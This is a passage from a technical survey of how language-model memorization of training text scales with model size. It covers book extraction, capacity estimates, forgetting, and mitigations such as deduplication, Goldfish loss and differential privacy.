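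The rates differed between families by up to a factor of 100. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, reproduced nearly 10% of its test passages, while the first generation of OLMo models had the lowest rates. Within Pythia, a 170-fold increase in size raised the rate about fivefold. Parameter counts are therefore a poor guide to which of two unrelated models has memorized more. More capable models don't necessarily memorize at a higher rate. OLMo 3 has a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger training set.

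The kind of text that models memorize also changes with size. In the Pythia models, ordinary prose made up 5.5% of memorized passages at 1 billion parameters and 8.6% at 12 billion. In OpenLLaMA, an open family trained on web text, code and books, that share rose from 21.9% at 3 billion to 28.1% at 13 billion. The total memorization rate also rises with size, so the amount of memorized prose grows faster than the total. This matters for copyright and privacy because a leaked paragraph is usually a bigger concern than a leaked list of numbers.

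Larger models also tend to need shorter prompts to reproduce memorized text. Chen and colleagues shortened the 32-token prompts to find the fewest tokens that still produced each memorized passage. In most families, this number fell as models grew to about 7 billion parameters. It then often levelled off up to 13 billion, and in the OLMo models it fell again at 32 billion. The trend is less regular than the one for the memorization rate, but it implies that memorized text can be easier to extract from larger models.

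### Whole books

Averages over millions of short passages give little information about any one work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, examined 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. Their main measure is coverage, the share of the book that lies in at least one continuation whose probability is above a threshold.

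Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books, but Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the opening words, it generated a near-exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book, with differences mainly in formatting. Yet the same model could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, the collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that these titles came from.

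Larger models generally memorized more, but not for every book. The table gives coverage of two novels, counting only continuations that the model had at least a 50% chance of generating.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.08% | 0.26% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion parameters | 4.40% | 0.10% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 43.26% | 0.12% |

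On *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the smallest of the three models has the highest coverage, although all the figures are tiny. Even within one family, the largest model isn't always the most likely to reproduce a passage. Among the Llama 1 models, the 30-billion-parameter version had the highest probability of completing one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, at about 35%.

Most of the comparisons by Cooper and colleagues don't isolate size. The two Llama models in the table are almost equally large, but the newer one's coverage of Harry Potter is ten times higher. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *The Alchemist*, at a lower threshold, was 49.1%, while similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba reached only 3.9% and 5.8%. Differences in training must explain most of such gaps. Comparing the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 is a closer test of size. The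 larger one had memorized most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, while most of the book could not be extracted from the smaller one, even with 800-token prompts.

*Extracting books from production language models* reports recovering between 4% and 96% of the first Harry Potter novel from four commercial models. Their developers don't publish parameter counts, so the results don't show whether the differences are related to size.

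### The memo trap

All the tests so far ask a model to continue a text it has seen. Memo trap, the misquotation task mentioned earlier, asks the model to end a familiar text differently. It won a prize in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest run by McKenzie and colleagues. An instruction might ask for a sentence that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with "heavy". The model must choose between "heavy", which follows the instruction, and "fonder", which completes the proverb. The task has 936 examples, and people who checked a sample agreed with every intended answer.

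In most of the families tested, accuracy on memo trap fell almost steadily with scale, and GPT-4 did worse than random guessing. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. They ranked models by training compute, so their evidence doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count. Still, the result shows, as extraction tests can't, that memorized text can interfere with an instruction the model could otherwise follow easily.

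Strong expectations about text can also prevent exact copying. In another prize-winning task, models must repeat a sentence containing a typo, and larger models correct it more often. The two largest GPT-Neo models did much the same with the typo "United Kingdo" in the extraction test. A larger model's better grasp of normal English can therefore make it seem to have memorized slightly less than it has.

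The memo-trap trend may not be permanent, since six of the eleven prize tasks turned out to be U-shaped. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei and colleagues also added one worked example to the prompt, and every task that had shown inverse scaling, including memo trap, became U-shaped or flat. Memo trap's steady decline therefore depended at least partly on the prompt. GPT-4's score without a worked example suggests that the trend had not reversed by early 2023.

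*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested how reasoning length affects performance on memo trap in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The two OpenAI models did better the longer they reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it, but reasoning for longer didn't lower its accuracy further. Because these comparisons vary only how long each model reasons, they don't show whether a larger model is still more easily trapped than a smaller one of the same generation.

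## Why larger models memorize more

A larger model might memorize more because it has more storage capacity, because it needs fewer repetitions of each passage, or because it forgets less between repetitions. Researchers often test these explanations on random data. A model can't guess random data, so it can only predict it from memory. The experiments on capacity are the most precise, but capacity explains less of the trend in real language models than one might expect.

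### More room

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training small models on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. Recording one choice out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The amount memorized is again the number of bits that the model's predictions save, but with random tokens there is no general knowledge to subtract.

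The models memorized small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the total amount memorized eventually stopped rising. The level at which it stopped is the model's capacity. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter. The total is equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences.

Morris and colleagues estimate that language models can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter, although individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. Each parameter took up 16 bits of memory, so the models used less than a quarter of it to store data. When they doubled the memory to 32 bits per parameter, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Capacity therefore depends mostly on the number of parameters and very little on how precisely the computer stores them.

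This figure implies that a language model can store only a tiny part of its training text word for word. Take a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is a real combination:

- Capacity: 8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes
- Training text: 15 trillion ÷ 50 = 300 billion passages of 50 tokens
- Average room: 28.8 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.1 bit per passage

In the earlier example, memorizing a 50-token passage took nearly 50 bits. At that rate, the model could store about 580 million passages, or 0.2% of the total, if it stored nothing else. It can therefore memorize only a small fraction of passages word for word. These are probably the ones that occur many times, because storing a passage once helps the model predict it every time it recurs.

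Memorization grows much more slowly than parameter count, so larger models use a smaller share of their capacity for verbatim text. In the Pythia models, a 170-fold increase in parameters raised the memorization rate only about fivefold. Most of the extra capacity presumably goes to general patterns of language, which help predict far more text than any one memorized passage does.

Morris and colleagues saw signs of this when they switched from random tokens to web text without duplicates. Models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. As the dataset grew beyond that point, they memorized less and got better at predicting unseen text. With the largest datasets, they completed training passages hardly more often than passages they had never seen. Capacity therefore limits how much a model can memorize, but a model trained on much more text than it can hold may reproduce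 far less than that limit.

### Why capacity estimates differ

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, also found that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. However, they estimated only 0.5 bits per parameter for models with one layer and 1 bit per parameter for models with twelve.

The most likely reason for the gap is the amount of training. Nguyen and colleagues trained their twelve-layer models on about 51 million sequences in total, counting repeats, while Morris and colleagues trained theirs on about 2 billion. Nguyen and colleagues also repeated some sequences far more than others. Under their sampling rule, the most common sequence appeared about 4.2 million times and the rarest about 42 times. Their models were still improving slowly when training stopped.

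The counting rules also differed. Nguyen and colleagues credited a model with all 100 bits of a sequence if it predicted at least 90% of them correctly, and with none otherwise. This overstates memorization of sequences just above the threshold and ignores partial memorization below it. Morris and colleagues included partial memorization in their total.

Other experiments confirm that measured capacity depends on the number of presentations. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on invented biographies, presenting each fact 1,000 times, and found no more than 2.3 bits per parameter in any of them. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports that capacity in those experiments was about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 presentations and only 1 bit after 100. Too little training can even give a reading of zero, as in *How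 Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), which measured adapters, small sets of parameters added to existing models. On the largest dataset, most adapters learned the overall statistics of random tokens but didn't store a single sequence well enough to count.

Training time can't explain every difference, however. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to models that predict a single label and got 0.785 bits per parameter, so the figure of 3.6 is best treated as an estimate for one kind of model and task. A lower figure would strengthen the conclusion about the 8-billion-parameter model, which at 1 bit per parameter would have room for about 0.03 bits per passage.

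Basareh and colleagues question whether a model's capacity to memorize is proportional to its size. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts, showed each fact up to 40,000 times, and searched extensively for the best training settings. The width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) that a model needed to memorize every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They argue that earlier studies found a linear relationship because they trained models too briefly and tuned their settings too little. But Basareh and colleagues left the table of token representations, which grew with the dataset, out of their parameter count. If we include it, the total rises much faster than the logarithm, so the result is weaker evidence against a fixed number of bits per parameter than it first appears.

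### Faster memorization

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) found in *Memorization Without Overfitting* that larger models memorize training data sooner. They trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters repeatedly on the same 103 million tokens, and counted how many passes each needed before it correctly predicted 90% of the next tokens. Larger models needed fewer passes, even when several sizes used the same learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters.

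Next-token accuracy is a weaker test than verbatim reproduction, but the result is still hard to explain by a lack of capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter, even the smallest model had a capacity of about 4.4 bits for every token in the dataset, and it did reach 90% accuracy, though it took longer than the larger models.

One possible reason is that larger models predict language better, so they have less to memorize in each passage. In the earlier 50-token example, raising the initial probability of each token from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut that amount from 50 bits to 37. Nguyen and colleagues removed this advantage by training on random sequences of zeros and ones, and larger models still memorized faster.

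The experiment used 100,000 sequences of 100 bits each. Their frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution, proportional to 1/rank, so the tenth most common sequence appeared a tenth as often as the most common. For each sequence, the researchers recorded when the model first predicted 90% of the bits correctly and how many times the sequence had appeared by then.

Rarer sequences needed fewer presentations before the model memorized them. In the twelve-layer models, a sequence at rank 1,000 needed about 1/25 as many presentations as one at rank 10. It also appeared only 1/100 as often, so the model memorized it about four times later in training. By then, practice at memorizing other sequences had apparently made the model better at memorizing, an effect Nguyen and colleagues call meta-memorization.

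### The memorization-rate law

To estimate how quickly this improvement happens, let r(t) be the number of bits the model stores when it sees a sequence at training step t. Let R(t) be the sum of r over all steps up to t. If the sequence at rank k makes up a share p_k of all presentations, the model has stored about p_k × R(t) bits of it by step t. It has memorized a sequence of b bits at the step τ_k when

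p_k × R(τ_k) ≈ b

Suppose that p_k is proportional to k^(−ρ), that the number of presentations needed, n_k, is proportional to k^(−α), and that r(t) is proportional to t^β. The rate exponent β then follows from the other two:

1. The number of presentations is the sequence's share times the elapsed steps, n_k ≈ p_k × τ_k, so τ_k is proportional to k^(ρ−α).
2. Summing t^β over time makes R(t) proportional to t^(β+1), so R(τ_k) is proportional to k^((ρ−α)(β+1)).
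3. All sequences have the same length b, so R(τ_k) must also be proportional to 1/p_k, which is k^ρ.

The exponents in steps 2 and 3 must be equal, so (ρ − α)(β + 1) = ρ, which gives

β = α/(ρ − α)

In this experiment ρ = 1. The measured α was about 0.7 for twelve-layer models, which gives a β of about 2.3, and 0.85 for one-layer models, which gives a β of about 5.7. Doubling the training time would multiply the memorization rate by about 5 in the twelve-layer models and by about 50 in the one-layer ones. The one-layer figure is very uncertain because small changes in α change β a lot when α is close to 1. An α of 0.8 would give a β of 4, and 0.9 would give 9.

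Within each type of model, α was about the same at every size, so larger models didn't speed up more steeply. However, the number of presentations needed stopped falling at a fairly low rank in small models, while in larger ones it kept falling for much rarer sequences.

The derivation assumes that a model never loses the bits it has stored. If models did forget, but forgot less as training went on, the estimated rate would rise even if each presentation stored the same amount. A second experiment is better evidence of faster learning. After 40,000 steps, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new random ones. Accuracy dropped to chance, but then rose faster than it had at the start of training. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after a single presentation, which better retention between presentations can't explain.

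### What a model reuses

Something general must have carried over to the new sequences. Nguyen and colleagues looked for it in the two main parts of a transformer. Attention layers gather information from earlier positions in the text, and feedforward layers process the result at each position separately.

In one experiment, a one-layer model trained on one set of sequences and then on another, and forgot the first set. Restoring its old feedforward parameters while keeping the new attention parameters made it predict the first set better than chance again. The old feedforward parameters must therefore have held information about those particular sequences.

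Researchers showed a model 1,000 sequences it had never seen and tested whether a simple classifier could use the model's internal signals to tell the sequences apart. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time with the output of the attention layer, but well below 50% with the output of the feedforward layers. Attention seems to learn a general way of telling sequences apart, which the feedforward layers can use to store new ones.

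On this account, larger models memorize faster because their attention layers pass on more information about each sequence. Nguyen and colleagues also built a simplified memory system with a limited channel between its two parts. When they widened the channel, the system recovered faster after a change of data. This shows that the mechanism could work, but not that it causes the difference between large and small language models.

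Song and Ye offer a simpler explanation, in which speed follows from room. They trained small transformers on random labels and found that the number of passes needed depended almost entirely on f, the share of the model's capacity that the data would fill:

passes ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11 f)

If a dataset fills 40% of a small model's capacity, this formula gives about 1,030 passes. In a model with ten times the capacity, the same data fill 4%, and 19 passes are enough. Spare capacity may explain part of the speed difference between models, but it can't explain why practice helps a model of fixed size learn a second random dataset faster than the first, because both datasets fill the same share of the model.

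The evidence from real text is mixed. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) gave Pythia models additional training and found that larger ones memorized the new material faster. Eichin and colleagues studied Pythia's original training, and their results contradict the claim that larger models memorize faster. However, they studied only 32 passages of each kind per model, and chose them from passages that the model had memorized by the end of training. The larger models' samples could therefore include harder passages that the smaller models never memorized, which would hide an advantage in speed.

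### Less forgetting

A model keeps training after it sees a passage, and each later step can undo some of what it stored. To measure this, Tirumala and colleagues inserted a batch of unfamiliar text once and then resumed normal training. Accuracy on that batch fell quickly, then levelled off at what they call the forgetting baseline. This baseline was higher in larger models, which suggests that they retained more. But larger models would also have predicted more of the batch correctly without seeing it, so some of the difference probably comes from general skill at predicting text.

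*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) explains how size could reduce forgetting. Its theory starts with a model that learns 32 simple tasks but can represent only a limited number of features. Training favours features with higher utility, which is a task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance to that task. Suppose that a common task makes up half the data and its features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, while a rare task makes up 0.25% of the data and its best feature has importance 1. The common task's fourteenth feature has a utility of 0.5/14² ≈ 0.0026, slightly more than the 0.0025 of the rare task's best feature. A small model would therefore represent fourteen of the common task's features before it represented any of the rare task's.

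A small model learns something whenever a rare example appears, but it still makes errors on common tasks, and the updates that correct those errors overwrite what it has just learned. Huang and colleagues call this interference. A larger model has enough capacity to learn the common tasks well, so those tasks produce only weak updates, and what the model learned from the rare example lasts until the example appears again.

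One experiment tested this by withholding the rare task for a while and then presenting all the missed examples at once, which left the task's overall frequency unchanged. Longer gaps hurt models of every size, but small ones much more. Small models briefly learned the task from each batch and lost it before the next, while large ones built on what they had retained.

Huang and colleagues then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with artificial tasks, such as comparing two tokens according to a hidden order. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. The researchers measured interference by calculating the similarity between the updates from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the artificial task. A similarity of zero means that the two don't affect each other. The similarity averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model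 and varied widely from batch to batch, while in the 1-billion-parameter model it stayed close to zero. This is good evidence that larger models have less interference in a realistic setting, but the models were learning rules that they could apply to new examples, not storing exact passages.

Eichin and colleagues provide more direct evidence on verbatim text. In Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they estimated how updates from other training data would change the loss on memorized passages. For heavily repeated passages in the 1-billion-parameter model, those updates tended to raise the loss, which weakens memorization, mainly in the lower layers. Weight decay, a standard procedure that steadily shrinks the parameters, also raised the loss. Both effects weakened as models grew, and in the largest models weight decay slightly lowered the loss on average.

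Passages with five or fewer copies showed little interference in the 1-billion-parameter model. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory that interference erases rare material, because the sample contained only passages that the model had memorized. Rare passages that were easy to overwrite would have disappeared before the sample was taken. The method also uses simulated updates, because Pythia's developers didn't publish everything needed to reconstruct the real ones.

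Forgetting depends partly on how much of a model's capacity is already used. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained two 6-million-parameter models, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then trained both further on Spanish. With a penalty for changing earlier predictions, the first model could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, while the second could improve only by forgetting English. Among models that had reached the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, although mixing in old data reduced forgetting much more than size did.

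Larger models don't always forget less. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) also found more forgetting in small models, which it attributes to a lack of capacity, but *CapTrack* (2026) compared abilities before and after post-training and found no consistent relationship with size for most of them. In a very small network studied in *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), forgetting increased with size until the network was about as large as its task required, then declined. These studies measured skills or average loss, so they don't settle how well models retain exact passages or whether backdoors follow the same pattern.

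### Telling the explanations apart

Only a limit on capacity predicts that a small model will fail to memorize all of a large enough dataset, however long it trains. If small models just memorized more slowly, they would catch up with enough training. The plateau in memorization that Morris and colleagues found is strong evidence for a capacity limit, at least with random data.

If larger models memorize more because they learn faster, the gap between large and small models should appear immediately after they see a passage. Training on one set of data should also help with another, as Nguyen and colleagues found. If larger models memorize more because they forget less, the gap should grow with time after they see the passage, so the spacing of repetitions should matter more in small models even if the number of repetitions stays the same.

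Random data can't show how much each of these matters in real text. Real passages share words, phrases and facts, unlike random sequences, so a model can often use less capacity by learning a pattern instead of many separate examples. Nguyen and colleagues say they don't know whether this competition would strengthen or weaken meta-memorization.

The amounts of data also differ greatly. Song and Ye fitted their formula to datasets that would fill between 2% and 51% of a model's capacity. If each token of real text contained just 1 bit of new information, the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example would contain about 500 times as much information as the 8-billion-parameter model can store. The models in the random-data experiments of Morris and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues also had at most tens of millions of parameters, so applying the results to current language models means extrapolating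 a long way.

A modified version of Tirumala and colleagues' forgetting test could separate how quickly models learn real text from how well they retain it. Researchers would train models of several sizes once on unfamiliar passages and measure the probability each model assigns to each passage before that training step, immediately after it, and at intervals from then on. If larger models had an advantage immediately after the step, it would be due to faster learning, while an advantage that appeared only later would be due to less forgetting.

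## Data and training choices that reduce memorization at any size

Developers can try to offset the extra memorization in larger models by changing the training text or how the model learns from it. Some of these changes affect memorization more than size does. Removing duplicates cut memorization of moderately repeated text to a third of its previous level in one test, whereas a tenfold increase in size only about doubled the memorization rate of the Pythia models. The methods work least well on text that appears on many websites in slightly different versions.

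### Repeated text

Carlini and colleagues grouped training passages by how many times they appeared in the data, from 2 to about 900. The share of passages that GPT-Neo models could complete rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies. Halving the copies therefore lowers the share by about the same amount whether a passage starts with 800 copies or 8, so removing half the copies of a famous text does little to reduce memorization.

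They also tested three models of 1.5 billion parameters that another team had trained on different versions of the C4 web collection: the original, one with near-duplicate documents removed, and one with repeated 50-token strings removed. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, the model trained without repeated strings had memorized 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on the original. According to *Merlin* (2026), the other team's own test had found a tenfold reduction. The threefold reduction here needn't match that, since it covers only text with few copies and was measured by prompting the models with training data.

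Deduplication reduced memorization of passages that had up to about 100 copies, but not of more common ones. Carlini and colleagues suspect that it missed some copies of those. A program that searches hundreds of gigabytes for duplicates needs a simple definition of a duplicate, and a very common text probably has many versions that don't fit it. *Merlin* cites an estimate that a near copy contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact one, so 100 missed near copies would contribute about as much as 80 exact ones.

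The larger the model, the further a developer must reduce duplication. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, including book passages that they repeated between 1 and 128 times. The 1-billion-parameter model needed about 64 exposures to a passage before it could reproduce much of it, the 3-billion model about 32 and the 8-billion model about 16. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters would thus cancel the benefit of cutting the number of copies to a quarter.

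Xu and colleagues extrapolate that a model with 70 billion parameters might need only two or three exposures. A power law through their smallest and largest models gives about four. If either estimate is right, deduplication could do little to reduce memorization. But both may be too low for models that train on trillions of tokens, because spreading the same number of copies through more text weakened memorization in the Hubble experiments described earlier.

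### Why OPT memorized less than GPT-Neo

The OPT models are the clearest case of data and training outweighing size. Memorization rose with size within the OPT family, but the model with 66 billion parameters completed a smaller share of passages from the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million.

Carlini and colleagues offer two explanations. OPT's developers had deduplicated their data, so careful preparation may have prevented memorization. But their dataset also left out some of the Pile's text and added other sources, so OPT may have memorized passages that the test didn't include. Carlini and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations without OPT's training data.

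Google later ran into the second problem with its own models. *Gemma* (2024) first compared the Gemma models with the older PaLM models on text from PaLM's training data. Gemma's memorization rate looked much lower, but Gemma had trained on little of that text. On Gemma's own training data, its rate was comparable to PaLM's. OPT's low score could partly have the same cause, though deduplication probably helped too.

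Model size therefore predicts memorization within a model family but not across families. A fair comparison requires testing each model on text from its own training data.

### Goldfish loss

Developers can also change the training objective. T5's gap-filling objective may be one reason why it memorized less than GPT-Neo. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, propose a smaller change that keeps ordinary next-token prediction:

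1. The model processes a whole training passage and gives a probability for every next token, as usual.
2. A fixed rule selects about one token in k, and the training algorithm leaves those tokens out of the loss.
3. The parameters change only to improve the predictions of the other tokens. The dropped tokens still serve as context for whatever follows them.
4. When the trained model tries to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each dropped token. A wrong guess usually sends the rest of the output in another direction.

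In symbols, the loss is

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

where Gᵢ is 0 for a dropped token and 1 for the others, and |G| is the number of tokens that remain.

The protection grows quickly with the length of the passage. Suppose a model gives memorized tokens a probability of 0.999. With ordinary training, it would reproduce 256 tokens in a row 77% of the time. If training drops every third token and the model can guess those with probability 0.95, the figure falls to about 1%. For 16 tokens, the figure falls only from 98% to 75%, so the model can still reproduce short strings if their missing tokens are easy to guess.

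The rule must drop the same tokens whenever a passage recurs, because otherwise the model would learn the missing tokens from another copy. Hans and colleagues therefore use a hash function, which turns the preceding 13 tokens into a random-looking number that is always the same for the same tokens. If the number falls below 1/k, training drops the next token. If they hashed only 7 tokens, the model might never learn that "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" ends in "Power".

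"Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!" reports an extreme test in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was trained for 100 passes over the same 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of them with the ordinary loss and none with Goldfish loss at k = 4. The Goldfish model still reproduced longer fragments than a model that had never seen the articles. An attacker can sometimes recover more text by searching through many continuations, especially if training left few tokens out of the loss. Goldfish loss also does much less to hide whether a document was in the training data than to prevent verbatim copying.

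The main drawback is extra training. At k = 4, a model needs about 26.7 billion tokens of text to learn from 20 billion of them. Hans and colleagues found that a model trained this way predicted new text about as well as an ordinary model. Xu and colleagues dropped only 2% of tokens, which by the same arithmetic requires about 2% more text. Their 8-billion-parameter Goldfish model matched or beat the ordinary one on nearly every benchmark.

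At a drop rate of 2%, a 50-token passage has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing no dropped tokens. The model could then learn the whole passage, and a standard extraction test could still succeed. For a 500-token passage, the chance is about 0.004%. This rate therefore defends against copying whole pages but offers little protection for a phone number.

Goldfish loss weakened the effect of size in these experiments but did not remove it. Xu and colleagues scored 500-token continuations with ROUGE-L, which measures shared word order and gives unrelated text a score of about 0.18. After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the Goldfish models stayed below 0.4. Their scores still tended to rise with size and the number of exposures.

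*Democratizing AI* (2025) provides some evidence from much larger models. It describes existing models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters that were trained further using Goldfish loss, with half the tokens dropped. Exact reproduction fell to about the level for text not included in the further training. It rose slightly in the 405-billion-parameter model, probably because that model had already learned some of the dropped tokens from Wikipedia in its original pretraining.

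### The Apertus models

The largest test of Goldfish loss from the start of pretraining is Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters from Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, trained both on 15 trillion tokens. They inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, into the training data up to 128 times each.

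Neither model showed measurable memorization of the inserted passages as a group, even with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens. With 500-token prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged a ROUGE-L score of 0.188 on passages it had seen 128 times and 0.178 on passages that the team had not inserted. Its greedy output often got stuck in repetitive loops, which could have hidden some memorization. The team therefore repeated the test with sampling, which produced more varied text, and the scores were again close, at 0.180 and 0.175.

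A 70-billion-parameter model can evidently see a book passage 128 times without becoming able to recite it. It is less clear that Goldfish loss alone explains this. The longest exact match averaged about 6 or 7 tokens after 128 exposures, compared with 5 for passages that were not inserted. If Apertus dropped 2% of tokens, as in the experiments by Xu and colleagues (all four of whom also worked on Apertus), a model that had learned everything else would typically copy about 50 tokens before reaching a dropped one. The much shorter matches suggest that Apertus learned very little of these passages.

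The amount of other text is a likely reason, since the inserted copies were spread over trillions of tokens, while Xu and colleagues used 83 billion in total. Training a second Apertus model with the ordinary loss would have settled the question, but the 70-billion-parameter run alone took about 6 million GPU hours. Both sizes scored at the test's floor, so we also can't tell from this test whether the larger model would memorize more if the passages appeared thousands of times.

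Near copies remain a weakness. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 had a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.7, and all 22 came from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the US Constitution. These works appear many times in the web data, with different line breaks and spacing. Apertus's rule decides which tokens to drop from the preceding 50 tokens, so one extra line break can change which ones it drops. The model can then learn from one version what it missed in another. These works also have far more than 128 copies, so the results don't separate the effect of inconsistent dropping from that of repetition.

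### Position and batch size

The position of a passage in the training sequence also matters. Xu and colleagues found that their models reproduced text most readily when the prompt came from the beginning of a sequence. Given the first 50 tokens of passages it had seen 128 times in training, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens perfectly for 248 of 500 passages. When the prompt started slightly later, reproduction dropped sharply in all three model sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model then reproduced text no better than the 3-billion-parameter one, so the size trend largely disappeared in that range.

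A developer could exploit this by placing sensitive text deep inside training sequences. Xu and colleagues report that doing so greatly reduced extraction without harming general performance, but they tested only greedy decoding, so sampling might still extract the text. Smaller batches, which update the model's parameters after fewer passages, slightly reduced memorization for the same amount of training text.

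### The rates that developers publish

*Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites memorization rates of about 1% for two Google model families, PaLM and MADLAD-400, with roughly 50 tokens of context. The first Gemma models had a rate similar to PaLM's. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found a much lower rate for Gemma 3 than for any earlier Gemma or Gemini model in its comparison. Gemma 3 could also process images and was better at science, mathematics and languages other than English, so memorization fell while capability rose, at least across these Google models.

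The fall is smaller for near copies. In the first Gemma generation, counting continuations that differed from the original by up to 10% raised the measured amount of memorized text by about half. In Gemma 3, near copies were about 24 times as common as exact ones. If exact copying fell a hundredfold between these two generations, these ratios would mean that near copying only about halved. A developer that publishes only the exact rate could therefore greatly overstate its progress.

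The Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters memorized at nearly the same rate, though the 1-billion-parameter model memorized less. This is some evidence that the rise in memorization with size can flatten in a modern family. However, Google drew its test passages uniformly from different parts of the training data, and such a sample contains few of the heavily repeated passages on which the GPT-Neo models differed most.

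According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google filtered Gemma 4's pretraining data partly to reduce the risk of "recitation", meaning the output of memorized text. Such filtering is evidently compatible with large gains in capability. The largest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, scores 85.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 67.6% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

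### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, unlike the methods described so far, guarantees a limit on how much any one training record can change the resulting model. Usually, the training algorithm caps each record's influence on an update and adds random noise. In the simplest version of the guarantee, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection.

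Repeated text weakens this guarantee. If a passage appears in m records, removing all of them can change the probability by a factor of up to e^(mε). For example, if the limit is a factor of 2 for one record, it is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, for a passage that appears in ten. Differential privacy therefore works best for private details that occur once, which models rarely memorize word for word anyway, and worst for popular books and lyrics.

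In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested this weakness in VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy and released in 2025. Google had found no memorization in about a million uniformly sampled passages. Diwan and colleagues instead used about 14,500 passages that occurred at least five times in the Pile, and checked whether each model could supply a passage's last 50 tokens.

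| Model | Differential privacy | Exact copy | Up to 10% different |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Yes | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | No | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | No | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | No | 13.6% | 21.2% |

VaultGemma's exact rate is about 30% lower than those of the two models closest to it in size. The test had no unseen text as a control, so some of VaultGemma's completions may be good guesses. At least one was not, because it was the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters that nobody could predict. The contrast with Google's result shows that a uniform sample can show no memorization in a model that has memorized plenty of common text, so other published rates may also understate memorization.

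Differential privacy makes models much less capable. VaultGemma performs about as well as the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Differentially private training also requires more computation, and the model learns more slowly. A developer worried mainly about the reproduction of well-known text would give up a lot for a 30% reduction.

### Output filters

An output filter leaves the model unchanged and blocks text that matches the training data. It can store the training text in a Bloom filter, a compact record for quickly checking exact matches. Hans and colleagues point out that such a filter can miss near-duplicates. The near copy of *The Great Gatsby* described earlier, which differed by one space, would pass a filter that compared whole passages exactly.

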